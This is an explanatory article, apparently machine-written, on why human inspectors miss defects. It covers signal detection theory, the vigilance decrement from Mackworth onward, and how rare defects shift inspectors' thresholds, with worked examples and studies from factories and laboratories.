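# Human attention in repetitive inspection and the effect of rare defects

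## How inspection works and how its errors are counted

Visual inspection means checking products by eye before they go to the next stage of assembly or to a customer. An inspector compares items with a standard, one at a time, and passes or rejects each. The items look nearly alike and most are good. Inspectors miss some defects, and they tend to miss a larger share when defects are rare. Researchers have studied inspection since the early twentieth century and still disagree about why this happens.

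Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, report that the final check on production lines is still often manual. They studied the printing on Philips electric shavers. In an earlier project with the same manufacturer, Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues (2022) worked with pictures of the shaver's logo, which sometimes comes out doubled or interrupted. They write in *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* that as the process improves, defective shavers become scarcer and the risk grows that a tired operator will let one through.

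When defects are extremely rare, a human check stops being useful. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives the example of production systems with one defect per million items. In such systems, the factory monitors the process itself. If the average of some measurement has drifted, defects have become more likely, even if nobody has found one yet.

### The steps of an inspection

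*Quality control in the optical industry* (Rebsamen, Boucheix and Fayol, 2010) describes the inspector's job in a spectacle-lens factory. She clears the lens of dust with compressed air and a cloth, then holds it in front of a fluorescent tube inside a black box. She searches its surface and interior for flaws such as white flecks, micro-grooves and bits of cotton, which mostly measure a few tenths of a millimetre. If she sees a possible flaw, she checks that it is not dust, then compares it with the standard, which depends on how severe the flaw is, which of three concentric zones it lies in, and how many flaws the lens has. The standard allows the most flaws in the outer zone, because the optician will recut the lens anyway. She then accepts or rejects the lens. The production target allows her about five seconds per lens.

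Other inspection jobs follow a similar sequence. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto, 2021), a study of aircraft-engine parts inspection, lists five steps: set up, present, search, decide and respond. Presenting the item is manual work, searching it takes attention, perception and memory, and deciding takes judgement and knowledge of the standard. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) adds a step between deciding and responding, in which the inspector identifies the type of defect. The type may determine whether the item is scrapped or reworked, and some types point to a machinery fault that production staff need to know about at once.

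Most errors arise in search, when the inspector never notices the defect, or in decision, when she notices it but judges it wrongly. The result for the customer is the same, but the remedies differ, because training in where to look will not help an inspector who already looks in the right place but misjudges the defect.

Rebsamen and colleagues separated detection from judgement by giving 18 working inspectors the same 50 lenses twice, a week apart. The first time, the inspectors only had to say whether a lens had any defect. The second time, they did the full inspection and judged whether the lens was acceptable. Detection alone took 5.8 seconds on average and the full inspection took 9.6, so judgement added nearly four seconds. Some lenses had a defect just beyond the permitted limit. Inspectors overlooked about 11% of these defects in the detection test but passed 37% of the same lenses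 in the full inspection, so much of the loss came from judging the defects rather than detecting them.

Inspectors also have to judge when to stop searching. In the detection test, the inspectors spent 8.8 seconds on a flawless lens and 3.7 seconds on one with an obvious defect. An inspector can stop once she finds a defect, but on a flawless lens she stops only when she feels she has looked long enough. Researchers call this point the quitting threshold. If she stops too soon and misses a defect, she makes a search error.

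On aircraft the balance between the two kinds of error came out differently. For the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, twelve experienced airline inspectors spent two days checking a Boeing 737 and a set of metal panels with cracks of known length beside the rivets. The researchers filmed the work on the panels. If an inspector paused at a rivet and moved his head or flashlight for another view, they took it that he had seen something and was deciding about it. If he moved straight on past a crack, they counted a search error. (A crack that he glimpsed and dismissed in an instant would also land in that group, so the method probably overstates search errors somewhat.)

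Eleven of the twelve sets of tapes were usable. The inspectors located only 44% to 69% of the cracks. The share of located cracks that they reported varied far more, from fewer than half for one inspector to all of them for some. An inspector's overall detection rate is the product of these two rates. Inspector 7 located 53% of the cracks and reported all of those, for an overall rate of 53%. Inspector 2 located nearly as many, 49%, but reported only 44% of those, for an overall rate of about 20%. On the aircraft itself, however, Inspector 2 found all but one of 13 conspicuous flaws. The researchers concluded that the cracks in the panels had probably not looked the way he expected cracks to look. They recommended helping all inspectors with search but only a few with decisions.

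### Hits, misses and false alarms

Prevalence is the share of inspected items that are defective. A miss is a defective item that the inspector passes as good, and a false alarm is a good item that the inspector reports as defective. The hit rate is the share of defective items that the inspector reports. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues point out that a false alarm wastes a good product, while a miss lets a defect continue down the line.

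The hit rate alone is a poor guide to an inspector's skill, because anyone can raise it by reporting more items. On the cracked panels, two of the FAA's inspectors had similar hit rates. Inspector 6 reported 73 of the 117 cracks and Inspector 7 reported 69. But Inspector 6 also reported cracks at 40 of the 382 sound rivet sites, while Inspector 7 did so at only 2. In practice, each of these false reports would have sent someone to check the rivet with an instrument.

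Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the early 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates an inspector's skill from their readiness to report a defect. Embrey gives the example of a person who checks coins by their look, their weight and the sound they make when dropped. No two coins give quite the same impression, even when both are good. Suppose the impressions of each coin add up to a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that the coin is bad. Plotted on a graph, the good coins form a bell-shaped curve around a low value and the bad coins form another around a higher value. The curves overlap, so some good coins seem worse than some bad ones. The inspector has to set a cut-off, and reports every coin whose evidence lies above it.

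Two numbers then describe the inspector. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and it shows how well the inspector can tell bad items from good ones. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate (the share of good items that the inspector reports):

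d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the peak of a bell curve, in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Half of the curve lies below its peak, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the peak, so z(84%) is 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is −1. A d′ of 0 means that the inspector is guessing. A c of 0 means that the cut-off is midway. A positive c means that the inspector is conservative, demanding more evidence and so missing more defects but raising fewer false alarms. A negative c has the opposite effect.

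An inspector can have good reasons to move the criterion. Embrey mentions the expected number of defects, the consequences of each kind of error and pressure from colleagues. An inspector should reject a spacecraft part on the slightest suspicion of a defect. An inspector who knows that too many rejections could lead to a workmate losing his job may accept borderline items.

The formulas assume that good and bad items vary equally, but a version of the theory with unequal curves fitted Embrey's results from people who scanned photographs of nuclear-particle tracks. The formulas also treat the whole inspection as one judgement. A defect that the inspector never looks at lowers the hit rate and adds no false alarm, so a careless search lowers d′ and raises c even if the inspector's standard of evidence has not changed.

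### An inspector with 10,000 items

Take an inspector who checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are defective. The prevalence is 1%.

| | Reported as defective | Passed as good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective items | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Good items | 661 | 9,239 | 9,900 |

The hit rate is 93%, and z(93%) is 1.48. The false-alarm rate is 661 out of 9,900, or 6.7%, and z(6.7%) is −1.50. So d′ is 1.48 + 1.50, or about 3, and c is about 0, which means the inspector is capable and has no bias toward passing or rejecting items. Even so, only 93 of the 754 rejected items are defective, about one in eight, because good items are so plentiful that a small percentage of them outnumbers all the defects. The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of skill here, because this inspector gets 93% of the items right, while someone who passed everything without looking would get 99%.

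If the hit rate drops to 69%, the inspector misses 31 defects instead of 7. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, stress that such a drop can happen in two ways. The inspector may have become worse at telling good items from bad. If d′ falls from 3 to 1 while c stays at 0, false alarms rise to about 3,050. Or the inspector may tell them apart as well as before but have become more reluctant to report defects. If d′ stays at 3 while c rises from 0 to 1, false alarms fall to about 60. Because the number of misses is the same in both cases, they can be distinguished only by the number of false alarms.

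### How accurate inspectors are

See and colleagues give error rates of 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks, a range they trace to work by Drury and Fox in 1975. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks come near one error in a thousand. See and colleagues also say that misses are much more common than false alarms. The range summarizes many different jobs, so any single job can fall outside it. When the FAA's inspectors checked 98 fittings inside the fuselage, 24 of which were cracked, the best inspector found 21 of the cracked fittings and the worst found 12.

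A large test of precision parts shows why accuracy figures should include both kinds of error. In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors from the US nuclear-weapons industry checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. By the formulas above, these rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.3. The inspectors were much less able to tell good parts from bad than the imaginary inspector in the 10,000-item example, and they kept their hit rate up by rejecting freely.

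The lens inspectors, by contrast, were biased toward passing lenses. In the full inspection, the nine supervisors with more than 15 years' experience passed 32% of the bad lenses and rejected 4% of the good ones. The nine operators with less than a year's experience passed 19% and rejected 9%. The pooled rates give both groups a d′ of about 2.2, but c is 0.6 for the supervisors and 0.25 for the newcomers. By this calculation, experience had made the supervisors more reluctant to reject a lens but no better at telling good from bad. Rebsamen and colleagues calculated their indices differently and concluded that the supervisors were also better at telling them apart. Nine people per group is too few to settle much, but the comparison does show that inspectors can miss more defects without being worse at distinguishing good lenses from bad.

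Some widely repeated percentages are given without naming any such study. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, a post on a manufacturing blog, credits Joseph Juran, a pioneer of quality management, with the finding that full inspection is about 87% effective. Others give Juran's figure as 80%. In *100% Inspection*, a discussion among quality managers, RCW asked where the 80% came from, and nobody who replied could name the study. One of them recalled that it concerned complicated circuit boards and rightly objected that the figure could hardly apply to checking whether refrigerators had come out red. Without a source, readers cannot know the task, the prevalence or the false alarms behind a percentage, so it is better left out unless someone can trace it to a study.

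Researchers offer three main explanations for why inspectors miss defects, and why they miss a larger share of them when defects are rare. The first is that attention fades during a long run of monotonous checking, so detection falls over time, which is known as the vigilance decrement. The second is that inspectors adapt to the rarity of defects by demanding more evidence before reporting one or by searching each item less thoroughly. The third is inertia, in which "good" becomes the habitual answer after a long run of good items, and the inspector gives it to a defective item too.

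## The view that attention fades during a long run

If attention fades during a long run, an inspector who has been checking for an hour misses some defects that she would have caught in the first ten minutes.

Psychologists studied inspectors in factories before they took the question into the laboratory. Wyatt and Langdon's *Inspection processes in industry* (1932) was a preliminary report for Britain's Industrial Health Research Board. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, list it among the studies in which performance fell as the task went on. But on a working line it is hard to know how many defects pass in a given hour, or whether the later ones are as easy to see as the earlier ones, so a researcher has to control both to show that time itself causes the decline.

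### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British aircrew flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reason to pay attention, yet they missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the aim was to find the best length for a shift.

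Mackworth built a test that reproduced the monotony of watching a radar screen and little else. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps instead of one, which the observer had to report. io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double jumps per half-hour. The pointer moved about 1,800 times in half an hour, so the prevalence of double jumps was about 0.7%. (Shalev gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, which would make it 1%.) Double jumps were about as rare as defects were for the inspector with 10,000 items.

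*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 National Academies Press review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and then more slowly until the end. Other people watched for one hour, or for two half-hours with a break between them. The break fully restored their performance.

Mackworth also tried to raise detection partway through a two-hour watch. One group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and told them to try harder. Detection then rose sharply, although waiting for the call had lowered their performance overall. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, but the warning made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025),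 in *The vigilance decrement*, class the telephone call as an interruption rather than encouragement. Either way, people who had been missing double jumps an hour into the watch could still see them.

Later researchers found the same decline in many other tasks. Teichner concluded from a 1974 review that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. If inspection follows the same course, an inspector who works for two hours without a break spends most of that time at her lower level, and a supervisor who compares the second hour with the first would see only a small part of the drop.

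Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) cite studies in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* in which lifeguards became markedly worse at spotting drowning swimmers within ten minutes of continuous watching, regardless of experience. But the typical curve of declining attention is an average over many people. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow it closely and that some experiments find no decline at all.

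### What makes the decline steeper

Jerison, and later Warm and Berch, put the influences on a watcher's performance into one expression:

P = f(M, S, U, B, C)

P is performance. M is the sense that picks up the signal, such as sight or hearing. S is how noticeable the signal is (its salience), and U is the uncertainty about when and where it will come. B is the background of ordinary events around the signal, and C is the complexity of the task. Nobody knows the function f, so the expression cannot predict how many defects an inspector will miss. It is still a useful checklist of factors to consider in conveyor-belt inspection.

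The event rate, which is the number of items per minute, good and bad together, may matter most. When it is high, people detect fewer signals and their performance usually falls further over time. Suppose ten jars a minute pass an inspector and 3% of them are cracked, which makes 18 cracked jars an hour. If the belt runs three times as fast and there are still 18 cracked jars an hour, the prevalence drops to 1%. Poor detection on the fast belt could then come from the rarity of the cracks rather than the pace. Several researchers ruled this out by raising the number of signals in proportion to the number of events, as if the fast belt carried 54 cracked jars an hour. People still did worse at the faster pace, according to National Academies Press.

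Detection depends on the spacing of events as well as their speed. When events come at regular intervals, an observer can rest briefly between them. Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals irregular, so people had to watch continuously, and detection got worse. Jars arriving at irregular intervals would make the same demand on an inspector.

Strong signals are easier to detect, and performance declines less over time when people are looking or listening for them. When Corcoran and colleagues raised the volume halfway through a listening experiment, people detected more signals for the rest of the session. Better lighting might similarly help inspectors detect cracks in glass. People also detect more signals when each one stays in view for longer, up to about four seconds. At 30 jars a minute, an inspector who looks at one jar at a time has only two seconds for each, so a faster belt also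 reduces her viewing time.

Inspection depends mostly on sight, but people generally perform better and more steadily on listening tasks. One reason is that people can look away from a display. When Hatfield and Loeb arranged a display so that people could not avoid seeing it, performance rose to the level usual for listening tasks.

Inspectors can also lose attention while still looking at the belt. *Vigilance* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, describes short lapses in attention that become more frequent as the work goes on. In many jobs such a lapse only delays a response, but on a moving belt the jar may be gone by the time the lapse ends. The entry suggests letting inspectors fetch the items themselves, since a defect is less likely to pass during a lapse when the inspector sets the pace.

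Uncertainty about when or where a signal will appear also lowers detection. People detect more signals when they come at regular intervals, but a factory cannot control when defects occur. It has more control over where they appear. When signals can come from several places, observers concentrate on the most likely ones, so an inspector who has mostly seen cracks near the rim of a jar may neglect the base. If every jar arrives in the same position, the inspector at least does not have to find the rim and base each time.

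Some inspection tasks also rely on memory. In the 1970s, Parasuraman and Davies drew up a taxonomy of vigilance tasks that separates successive from simultaneous ones. In a successive task, the observer compares each item with a standard held in memory, while in a simultaneous task everything needed for the comparison is in view. An inspector who judges whether the glass of a jar is slightly too dark works from memory. If she checks whether the label is parallel to the rim, she can see both. The lens inspectors had to remember different limits for different zones, so their job was partly successive.

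Parasuraman tested the distinction by playing people 15 or 30 sounds a minute over three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous version, people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive version, every sound was a tone, and they listened for one slightly louder than the rest. The hit rate fell in every version, but people got worse at telling signals from other sounds only in the successive version at 30 sounds a minute.

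The boundary has since become less clear. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and others of 138 experimental conditions, in which that ability also declined in slow tasks and in simultaneous ones. Still, the distinction suggests an inexpensive improvement, which is to fix a jar of the right colour beside the belt so that the inspector does not have to remember the shade. The ILO entry recommends reference standards because direct comparisons are easier.

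Sleep loss also reduces detection. In one experiment with a simulated radar, people detected every target after six hours without sleep but only 70% after 66 hours. Milder sleep loss does harm too, most of all in the early morning, which is a problem for factories with night shifts.

Task complexity has no consistent effect on whether detection declines. Jerison asked observers to watch three displays at once, and their detection declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people watch 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. Jerison's result suggests that watching wears people out, while the later results suggest that people watch better when they have more to do.

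### Hard work or boredom

The psychologists Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argue that watching is hard work. The observer has to make one decision after another with little chance to recover, and this drains a limited supply of mental resources. Their theory explains why a fast pace hurts performance more in successive tasks, because holding a standard in memory already uses part of that supply.

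Much of the evidence for this view comes from asking people how demanding the work was. On the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens, people rate vigilance tasks near the top of the scale, and generally higher than mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. In one study, reported fatigue rose by 120% over a 40-minute watch. Frankenhaeuser and colleagues also found raised levels of the stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline in people who had spent three hours watching for brighter lights, a task the researchers had chosen because it was understimulating.

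These findings show that watching is tiring, but not that it uses up a limited resource. Sharpe and Tyndall object that the decline begins too quickly to be caused by a resource running out, and that a short break or a change of task reverses it too easily. Mackworth's telephone call is a good example of such a reversal, since it is hard to see how a brief message could have restored a resource that an hour of watching had used up.

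It is also unclear what the supply consists of. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss a proposal that it is the glucose available to active brain cells. Other cells nearby store a reserve in the form of glycogen, and people might draw on it only when a task seems to justify it. This could explain a sudden recovery, but Hemmerich and colleagues consider the evidence too weak to say whether the proposal is right.

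In 1997, Robertson, Manly and colleagues proposed that when almost every item calls for the same response, the response becomes routine and people stop giving the task their full attention. Other researchers call this mindlessness. To study it, Robertson and colleagues showed people a stream of digits and asked them to press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. People who were absent-minded in everyday life made more errors on this test.

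Boredom would explain why people sometimes hold up better when a task is varied or demanding. It explains less well why performance can also decline on complicated tasks that never become routine. It also does not fit a result from Warm and others, in which absent-minded people did as well as everyone else on a traditional vigilance task but found it more demanding, as if they were making up for their absent-mindedness with extra effort.

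Grier, Warm and colleagues compared the two kinds of task directly in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). They asked 64 students to act as quality inspectors in an electronics factory. For 50 minutes, a screen showed 20 pictures of parts a minute, each for a fifth of a second. Each part was a large green dot with a smaller dot on either side. Both small dots were one centimetre from the large one in a good part, while one of them was half a centimetre further out in a damaged part. Five percent of the parts were damaged.

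Half the students pressed a key to reject damaged parts. The others pressed it to accept good parts and did nothing when they saw a damaged one, which should have made their responses more routine. If mindlessness causes the decline, the second group should have found the work less demanding and thought about it less.

Students who pressed for damaged parts and those who pressed for good parts began with almost the same detection rate. Detection fell in both groups over the 50 minutes, but it fell further among those who pressed for damaged parts. Those who pressed for good parts raised far more false alarms, rejecting 15.8% of good parts (about 30 every ten minutes) against 3.0% (about 6). Grier and colleagues suggest that switching between pressing and holding back caused some of these errors.

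The two groups gave almost identical workload ratings, both near the top of the scale and far above those of other students who had sorted playing cards. Both groups reported more distress than people normally report on the questionnaire, and more worry about their performance after the watch than before it. Grier and colleagues concluded from this that the students had been making an effort throughout.

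The results count against the idea that people get through a watch without thinking about it. They support depletion less strongly, and Grier and colleagues themselves describe it as gaining "by default". The students rated the workload only once, at the end, so the ratings cannot show whether effort rose or fell along with detection. The card sorting lasted only four minutes, too short to compare well with a 50-minute watch. A person can also find a task exhausting and still stop concentrating on it, and both groups scored low on task engagement, a measure that combines energy, motivation and concentration.

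### Attention that goes elsewhere

Later theorists Thomson, Besner and Smilek accept that watching takes effort, but they assume that people have the same mental resources at the end of a watch as at the beginning. They argue that the mind tends to wander by default and that keeping it on the task takes constant control. As this control weakens, more of those resources go to unrelated thoughts. On this account, the students in Grier and colleagues' experiment could have worked hard all along, because they had to keep pulling their attention back.

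This account also needs an explanation of why control slips. Sharpe and Tyndall propose that fatigue weakens control, an idea much like depletion. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, people instead adopt less effortful ways of doing the task as they learn how unlikely a target is. This is close to the view that inspectors adapt to rare defects. The evidence that control weakens is also mixed. One study found that people whose control declined more also lost somewhat more of their ability to detect targets, but another found no decline in control.

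Kurzban and colleagues offer a different explanation, the opportunity-cost model. A person watching a belt cannot do or think about anything else during that time. They propose that people keep weighing the value of the task against those alternatives, usually without being aware of it. As the watch goes on and little happens, the alternatives look better and people put less effort into the task. If this is right, a good enough reason to continue should restore performance. Rewards do improve detection, although Hemmerich and colleagues note that the improvement is brief.

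Rann and Almor tried to tell these explanations apart. In two experiments, a total of 123 people steered in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while responding to targets on the screen. Performance should decline when targets come quickly if the work exhausts people, and when they come slowly if it bores them. If people shift their priorities between the tasks, they might improve at one while getting worse at the other. They found some support for each explanation. But doing two tasks at once is very different from checking one jar after another, so the result is weak evidence about which explanation matters most on a production line.

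The latest reviews do not pick a winner either. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single theory will explain every decline, and that several causes often operate together in different proportions. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, reach a similar conclusion, but the new studies they introduce are awkward for simple depletion. Drody and colleagues and Schwartzman and colleagues found that performance declined less when people were more motivated or more interested in the task. People also let their minds wander less, and were less inclined to turn to other media. If their resources had simply run out, more interest should not have helped. (Smilek, one of the three editors, is also an author of the theory that control weakens, although the studies bear on Kurzban's model at least as directly.)

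Sharpe and Tyndall make the broader claim that perfect vigilance is impossible. They point to brain rhythms that make attention rise and fall several times a second, and to lapses even among elite soldiers and experienced meditators. This is a good reason not to design a factory's quality control to depend on inspectors never slipping, but it does not explain the vigilance decrement. An inspector whose attention lapsed equally often throughout a run would miss defects without getting worse over time.

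The view that attention fades must also explain why people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. The ILO entry describes one possible explanation, which psychologists call expectancy theory. Nobody can stay fully alert all the time. If defects are rare and come at random, an inspector usually sees only good items when she is most alert, and some defects arrive when she is less alert. Her extra effort seldom helps her find a defect, so she makes it less often as the run continues. When defects are common, the effort helps more often, so she has more reason to keep it up.

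If fading attention is the main reason people miss rare defects, the difference between the miss rates for rare and common defects should start small and grow during a run as the inspector learns to expect few defects. If people already miss a larger share of rare defects in the first few minutes, before their attention has had time to fade, something else must be responsible.

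## The view that inspectors adapt to how rare defects are

An inspector can be fully alert and still miss a larger share of defects when they are rare. Suppose she sees a faint mark on a jar that could be a crack or a trace of dust. If half the jars are cracked, she should reject the jar. If only one in a hundred is cracked, the mark is probably dust, and rejecting every jar with a faint mark will throw away many more good jars than bad ones.

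On this view, inspectors miss rare defects because they have learned how rare defects are and adapt to it. Their detection rate should therefore rise again when defects become more common, however long they have been working.

### The threshold that makes the fewest errors

Signal detection theory gives the size of the adjustment. If we measure each item's evidence of a defect in standard deviations above the average good item, good items follow a bell curve centred on 0 and defective items follow one centred on d′. The inspector rejects an item when its evidence exceeds a threshold x.

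Now suppose she raises the threshold very slightly. She used to reject the items in the thin strip between the old threshold and the new one, and now she passes them. The good items in the strip are false alarms that she avoids, and the defective ones are new misses. The change reduces her errors as long as the strip contains more good items than defective ones, so she makes the fewest errors where it contains equal numbers of both. If p is the prevalence and f is the height of the bell curve, this happens where

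p · f(x − d′) = (1 − p) · f(x)

The height of a bell curve at a distance x from its peak is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Dividing f(x − d′) by f(x) therefore gives e^(d′x − d′²/2), which has to equal (1 − p)/p, the number of good items for each defective one. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and dividing by d′ gives the best threshold, x*:

x* = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the two peaks. The rest is the criterion, c, of an inspector who makes as few errors as possible. At a prevalence of 50% there is one good item for each defective one, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the threshold lies midway. As defects become rarer, the threshold rises. For an inspector with a d′ of 3 who checks 10,000 items, the formula gives these results:

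| Prevalence | Best threshold | Share of defects missed | Missed defects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 334 of 5,000 | 334 |
| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 221 of 1,000 | 115 |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 51 of 100 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 3.80 | 79% | 8 of 10 | 1 |

In the earlier 10,000-item example, the inspector kept her threshold midway when 1% of the items were defective. She missed 7 defects and rejected 661 good items, 668 errors in total. With the best threshold she would make 63 errors, but 51 of them would be misses. She would miss about seven times as many defects, though she would be just as good at telling good items from bad.

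The adjustment is larger for less able inspectors, because the logarithm is divided by d′. The inspectors of precision parts in See's study had a d′ of about 1.4. If 1% of items were defective, an inspector with that d′ would make the fewest errors by passing almost every item, including more than 99% of the defects.

### What a miss costs

Making the fewest errors is a poor goal if one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the inspector should stop raising her threshold when the two sides of the strip cost the same, and the formula becomes

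x* = d′/2 + ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)]/d′

At a prevalence of 1% there are 99 good items for each defective one. If a miss also costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel and the best threshold is again the midway one. If each false alarm costs one unit, the inspector with the midway threshold, who makes 7 misses and 661 false alarms, costs 7 × 99 + 661 = 1,354 units. The inspector who makes the fewest errors, with 51 misses and 12 false alarms, costs 51 × 99 + 12 = 5,061.

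Airport screening is a more extreme case. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues cite one reported gun per 116,394 screenings in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024). If this were the true prevalence, a screener with a d′ of 3 who minimised errors would let through about 99% of the guns. To keep her threshold in the middle, she would have to treat a missed gun as more than 116,000 times as bad as a needless bag search. Many passengers might agree, but the screener sees the queue that needless searches cause every day and may never hear about a gun she missed.

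People do take rewards and costs into account, though apparently not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. When reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. Embrey describes a factory study by Sheehan and Drury in which inspectors checked batches of steel hooks that were 20% defective. The inspectors rejected few good hooks but missed many bad ones, even though misses were the more expensive error in that factory.

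### Early studies of defect rates

Industrial researchers Douglas Harris, in 1968, and J. G. Fox and Christine Haslegrave, in 1969, reported that inspectors detected a smaller share of defects when defects were rarer. The lower detection rate alone was not enough to tell whether inspectors had raised their thresholds for calling an item defective, so a few researchers began to analyse false alarms too.

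An early experiment counted against the adaptation view. In 1969 Wallack and Adams had seven inspectors check lots of 260 electrical cables, some with conductors that had been nicked or scraped when the wires were stripped. The proportion of defective cables in a lot was 5%, 15%, 25% or 35%. Inspectors gained one point for a correct verdict and lost three for either kind of error, so prevalence alone should have determined their threshold for rejecting a cable. But their thresholds did not match the best ones, or even follow the same order across the four defect rates. They were furthest off at 5%, where the inspectors should have been most reluctant to reject a cable.

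Embrey points out several weaknesses in this study. The inspectors had trained on lots with 15%, 35%, 60% and 80% defective cables, so they had no practice at 5%. The points were not worth any money. Wallack and Adams also calculated their thresholds assuming that good and bad cables varied equally, which their own data did not support. Even so, the inspectors showed no sign of adapting.

Drury and Addison (1973), in *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density*, had better data, from a British glassworks. According to Embrey, the product was colour television tubes. Inspectors checked every tube, and special examiners then rechecked samples of both the passed and the rejected tubes. Partway through the study, the factory moved the examiners closer to the inspectors, so the inspectors learned their results much sooner. The records cover 12 weeks before the move and 11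 weeks after it.

Nobody knew how many tubes were faulty. Drury and Addison worked it out from the share of tubes that the inspectors passed and the shares of passed tubes that the examiners found faulty and of rejected tubes that they found good. Any factory with a second check can do the same. In the 10,000-item example, if a recheck shows that 7 of the 9,246 passed items and 93 of the 754 rejected items are defective, the factory can calculate the prevalence, hit rate and false-alarm rate.

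For each week, Drury and Addison then compared the heights of the two bell curves at the inspectors' threshold. In the derivation above, the best threshold is the point where this ratio equals the number of good items per defective one, multiplied by the cost ratio. If the costs stay the same and the inspectors adapt correctly, a plot of the one against the other is a straight line through zero. The data fitted such a line, but only in the weeks after the change. (Caruso, Fox and colleagues have since pooled experiments on feedback and the criterion in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026).)

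Feedback should matter because an inspector has to know the prevalence before she can adapt to it, and without feedback she has little besides her own verdicts from which to estimate it. The inspector who makes the fewest errors at 1% prevalence rejects 61 of the 10,000 items. If she assumes that there are only 61 defects, she will estimate the prevalence at 0.6%, raise her threshold again and miss 58% of the defects instead of 51%.

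Drury and Addison suggested another reason, unrelated to minimising errors, why the inspectors' threshold moved. The factory judged the inspectors partly by the share of faulty tubes among those they passed, so the inspectors may have tried to keep this share constant. It is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the miss rate. An inspector who kept the share at her employer's target of, say, 0.5% would miss a tenth of the faults when 5% of the tubes were faulty, but half of them when only 1% were.

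Embrey cautions that the glassworks study's group results hide differences between individual inspectors. He was also surprised by how widely the threshold varied from week to week, because little else about the job had changed. The examiners may have been under the same pressures as the inspectors, in which case their verdicts were not an independent standard.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

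Psychologists who study visual search usually ask people to find a target, such as a letter T, among similar objects called distractors. In most of their experiments, at least half of the displays contain a target. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner made the targets rare in an artificial version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets at a prevalence of 50% and 30% of them at 1%. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010) describes a more realistic repetition, in which people looked for guns and knives in virtual bags, each assembled from X-ray images of 3 to 18 objects. People again missed a larger share of the targets when prevalence was low.

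The 7% happens to match the inspector with a d′ of 3 and a midway threshold. If Wolfe's observers had been like her and had minimised their errors, they would have missed 51% of the rare targets rather than 30%. By this comparison they went about two-thirds of the way to the best threshold. (The comparison is rough, because it assumes their d′ instead of calculating it from their false alarms.)

People miss rare targets more often than common ones even when they search for both in the same session. *Airport Scanner* is a smartphone game in which players look for 78 illegal items in X-rayed bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*,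 analysed millions of searches from the game and found that detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so a tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by roughly the same number of percentage points wherever it starts.

The same players looked for rare and common items at the same time, so fading attention does not explain this gap. But they had much less practice at recognising the rare items, and some of those items may have been harder to see. Becker and colleagues ruled out both problems in an experiment with 115 people, who searched for the letters T and L. One letter appeared in 40% of the displays and the other in 10%, and the computer chose at random which letter was rare for each person. People found 41.4% of the common targets and 36.8% of the rare ones. Neither tiredness nor the shape of the letters can account for this small difference.

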